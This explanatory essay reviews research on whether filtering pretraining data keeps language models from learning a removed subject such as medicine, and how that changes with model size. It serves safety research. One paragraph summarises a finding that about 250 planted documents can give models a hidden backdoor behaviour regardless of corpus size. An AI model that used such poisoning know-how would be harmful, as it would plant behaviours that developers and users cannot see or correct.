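Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

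surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole description. Surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose corpus ends in 1913. For a modern Llama model, by contrast, surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries and fell slightly for recent events. The contrast is good evidence that the date filters removed most later knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the historical models predicted any later events, because unfamiliar names and modern vocabulary can also make a description surprising.

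Luo and colleagues therefore also described events to the models and asked what they were and when they took place. The strict score required the correct year and some correct information beyond the description, while the lenient score ignored the year:

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events, strict (lenient) | Later events, strict (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
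| TypewriterLM, version with most fine-tuning data | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

TypewriterLM's score of 0.1% on later events is one event out of 1,168. The models clearly had not worked out 20th-century history from what came before it. But their low scores on earlier events show that they often failed to recall even things their corpus may have covered, so they would probably have missed subtle hints too.

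Even the few correct answers may come from text that the date filter missed rather than from inference. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to misdated books. Library catalogues sometimes date every volume of a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for pre-1914 text.

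Levine and colleagues had similar problems with Talkie. An earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the final version contained some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books can also add later facts to the training data, and the newest text-recognition software sometimes inserts them into its transcriptions. Yet Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict test for later events, so that test can miss leaks that Talkie's developers found by other means.

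History is also a poor test of inference, because text from 1913 doesn't determine what happened in 1918 the way distances to known cities can identify an unnamed one. Scientific discoveries are closer to the case that worries developers, since the evidence for a discovery often exists before anyone draws the conclusion. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether historical models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the photocopying process patented in 1942. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such a test would need a cleaner corpus than either team has produced so far, because one misdated physics journal from 1916 could give the model the theory it was supposed to discover.

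## Whether greater capability favours the filter or the learner

The historical models were weak, and a stronger model might infer more from the same text, as critics of scrubbing expect. GPT-4 inferred more from scattered hints than GPT-3.5 did, and later models may need even fewer hints. But researchers who trained models of several sizes on filtered data found what looks like the opposite. Filtering set larger models back further in the subject that had been removed.

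### Removing medicine token by token

The main evidence on this question comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to filter out medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities to be informative.

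Dropping whole documents is a crude way to remove medical text. The document filter flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens, so well over half of all pages contained some medical content and still passed the filter.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a small model to judge each token in its context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens:

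- **Masking** leaves the tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. The sentence stays coherent, but the model may still learn something about a medical word by using it to predict the words that follow.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. The cost is a text full of gaps.

In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, while doing less damage to its predictions of biology papers.

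### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. Let C be the computation used to train a filtered model, and C′ the computation with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

S = C / C′

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, so S was over 7,000. For document filtering, S was about 30.

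These numbers are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. Dividing 1.8 billion parameters by √7,000 gives about 22 million, and dividing by √30 gives about 330 million. The first is smaller than any model in the series, so the exact multiple of 7,000 is less certain than the large difference between the two methods.

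The multiples also sound more dramatic than the differences in prediction error, or loss, because loss falls slowly as compute (C) grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for instance, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 19% higher.

The effect did show up in the models' answers to medical questions. After fine-tuning on general multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their scores outside medicine hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge answers to common health questions. In the text, they describe the answers after token filtering as ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but a figure caption gives the difference as up to twenty times. One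 filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Document filtering had a milder effect.

Token removal also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suspect this was easier because the filtered model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

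### A wider gap does not mean a more ignorant model

The slowdown grew with model size, and Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. They mean that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Their loss curves show that larger filtered models do not know less medicine than smaller ones.

Suppose that the medical loss of unfiltered models follows aC^(−α) and that of filtered models follows bC^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

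S(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β is smaller than α, the slowdown grows with compute, but the filtered models' loss keeps falling as long as β is above zero. In the paper, the filtered models' curves fall with a shallower slope than the unfiltered models' curves, so the filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly.

For example, if β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model would still match an unfiltered model trained with ten times the compute of the one it matched before.

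A developer who worries about weapons cares mainly about the filtered model's absolute capability, since a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous even if an unfiltered one would be far more helpful. Still, a filter can be good enough if the filtered model improves slowly. On the same assumption about β, and starting from a slowdown of 7,000, a filtered model would need 7,000², or 49 million, times the compute to match the medical loss of the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model. The filter would then keep working for a long time, provided the curves continued in the same way at much larger sizes. Critics doubt this, mainly because of the text that filters miss.

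### Labelling errors

Even the best classifier Rathi and Radford trained disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the data filtered with those labels. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases each did less additional harm.

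Rathi and Radford's remedy is to filter more aggressively, removing many harmless tokens to catch more medical ones. This raised the models' loss on medical text but also made them somewhat worse at everything else. The researchers expect this side effect to be manageable in large models, which learn harmless subjects efficiently from the remaining text. But a model that can learn biology from less biology text may also be able to learn medicine from the few medical passages the filter missed.

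A filter can miss a large amount of text. VaultGemma's training corpus has 13 trillion tokens. If 1% of a corpus that size concerned an unwanted subject and a filter caught 99% of that text, 1.3 billion tokens on that subject would remain.

### GPT-2's French

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the classic example of a model learning from text that a filter missed. Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They still tested it on translation, by showing it pairs of English and French sentences followed by a sentence to translate.

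GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU when translating French into English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system at the time that was trained without translated examples scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It did better into English because it already wrote English well and needed only a rough idea of what the French meant.

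The result surprised the researchers, who searched the 40 gigabytes of training text and found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Much of it appeared in English pages. One writer quoted a French saying and gave the English in brackets. Another remarked that "perfume" sounded better as "parfum".

This is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears, because GPT-2 did not infer French from English. Its corpus contained French and even some translations. The result does show how little explicit material a model may need, and it helped motivate Rathi and Radford to filter tokens instead of documents. (Alec Radford worked on both papers.) A token filter could have removed the quoted saying and kept the rest of the page.

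GPT-2 was not unusual. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English corpora contain hundreds of millions of foreign tokens, even when these make up less than 1% of the text. That share is within the error rate of good language detectors. Models did better in a language when they had seen more text in it.

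### A larger model that recovered more

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports a direct comparison of how leftovers affect models of different sizes. The researchers trained scaled-down versions of Google's PaLM with one billion and eight billion parameters, once on text in many languages and once with the non-English text filtered out. They then tested translation into English from widely used languages, without giving examples:

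| Model | BLEU, all languages in training | BLEU, non-English text filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 17.3 |

Filtering almost eliminated the smaller model's ability, but the larger model kept 72% of its score. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models narrowed with size here, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it widened for medicine.

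The larger model could still translate, but only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. The paper suggests that it made better use of the foreign text that the language detector had missed and of the similarities between related languages. These similarities are a form of redundancy, since English shares thousands of words with French. Medicine probably overlaps less with other subjects, which may be one reason the results differ. Another may be that both PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, whereas Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more. The filter also worked better for less common languages. The larger model's score for translating from moderately common languages fell from 13.0 to 4.7.

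### How rare a fact can be

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why model size affects what is learned from text that a filter misses. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Learning rose sharply once biographies passed a threshold share of the training text. Models of 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at a 30% share, but about 80% of the facts in them at 40%. Below the threshold, more training hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography around 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

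Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by storing the patterns that are most useful for prediction, and a rare fact isn't worth the space until the model is large enough. Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact falls as a power of M, and their measurements gave approximately

f ∝ M^(−1.15)

A filter that removes 99% of the mentions of a fact makes the fact a hundred times rarer. By this formula, a model about 55 times larger (100^(1/1.15)) would still learn it.

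Rathi and Radford's largest model was only about 30 times the size of their smallest. Over a range like that, filtering could look increasingly effective because unfiltered models learned more medical facts while filtered ones stayed below the threshold. The gap would start to close only at larger sizes. This is only a possibility, since real medical facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and the biographies stated every fact outright. But Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models may reveal little about what larger ones will learn from rare data. They also found that larger Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models generally knew more obscure facts, with obscurity measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages.

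*Data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to create a hidden behaviour, raises a related worry. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If documents that a filter missed worked the same way, a filter for a corpus 20 times larger would have to miss a share 20 times smaller to be as effective. However, attackers write their documents to teach one simple behaviour, while a stray page on virology teaches only a fragment of a large subject.

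### Defences that tolerate missed documents

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use the poisoning result to argue that larger models need ever more accurate filters. They propose an alternative that allows for some documents being missed. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled as being on that subject change only that part. Unlabelled documents on the subject also tend to change mostly the reserved part, because it already specialises in that subject. After training, they set the reserved part's weights to zero.

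In one test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, so greater size favoured the defence. Those models are tiny, though, and the researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

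Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical documents less well. Filtering alone provides no training signal against medical knowledge, so it cannot counteract what the model picks up from the remaining pages.

To measure how well this lasted, Glarou and Jaggi counted how much medical text each model needed in later fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

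| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, and about nine times as much as after token filtering. General ability suffered little, although predictions of biology answers got worse. Suppression's advantage over token filtering was smaller on medical questions, where the two methods performed equally well after longer fine-tuning.

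The table partly supports both sides. Suppression held up better in larger models, but document filtering alone held up slightly worse, even though the larger models had a larger gap to close. The absolute amounts are also small, since even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and every method eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting and a stricter token filter at the largest size, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

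### How far the tested models are from current ones

Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, about 380 times as many, and it is not among the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody has tested whether the formula from Gu and colleagues holds across that range of sizes. If it does, a model the size of A.X K2 could learn facts around 900 times rarer than Rathi and Radford's largest model could.

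The strongest current models search the web and reason at length before answering, while the filtered models in these experiments did neither. Search can supply a missing fact, as can a user who pastes it into the prompt, and long reasoning might let a model derive it from the facts that remain in the training data. The scaling results don't measure either effect.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives monitoring software more to detect. They also point out that their experiment used much more capable models to label the data, whereas a developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use.

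The medical results are good evidence that a careful token filter works on small models without outside help. They give little reason to expect the same of a frontier model, particularly since the only comparison to reach eight billion parameters suggested the opposite.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It calls for experiments on when frontier models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data, and on how this changes with scale. A decisive experiment would have to show whether a model inferred an ability from innocuous data or learned it from dangerous material the filter missed. This is difficult with real-world topics because nobody can be sure that a filter caught everything.

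An invented science would solve that problem. Researchers could write thousands of documents about it, some describing observations and others stating the principles that explain them, and mix these into an ordinary corpus. They would then train models of several sizes on four versions:

1. a corpus with all the documents;
2. one without any statement of the principles;
3. one in which a fixed number of those statements remain, whatever the size of the corpus;
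4. one in which a fixed percentage remain.

Each model would have to state the principles and apply them to new problems, first with a short answer and then after long reasoning. A separate test would add a search tool. The researchers would report absolute scores as well as the slowdown.

If large models succeeded on the second version, they would have inferred the principles, and better labelling could not prevent it. If they succeeded only on the third and fourth, the problem would be leftover material, and the results would show how accurate a filter has to be at each model size. If scores stayed near zero on all three filtered versions while the unfiltered models did well, the defenders of filtering would be right, at least up to the largest size tested. Repeating the experiment with medicine would show whether the invented science was unusually easy or hard to infer.

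The obstacle to this experiment is the cost of compute. If training data is scaled in proportion to model size, training one 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,500 times as much compute as training Rathi and Radford's largest, and the experiment needs at least four such models. Few organisations other than the leading AI companies could afford that.
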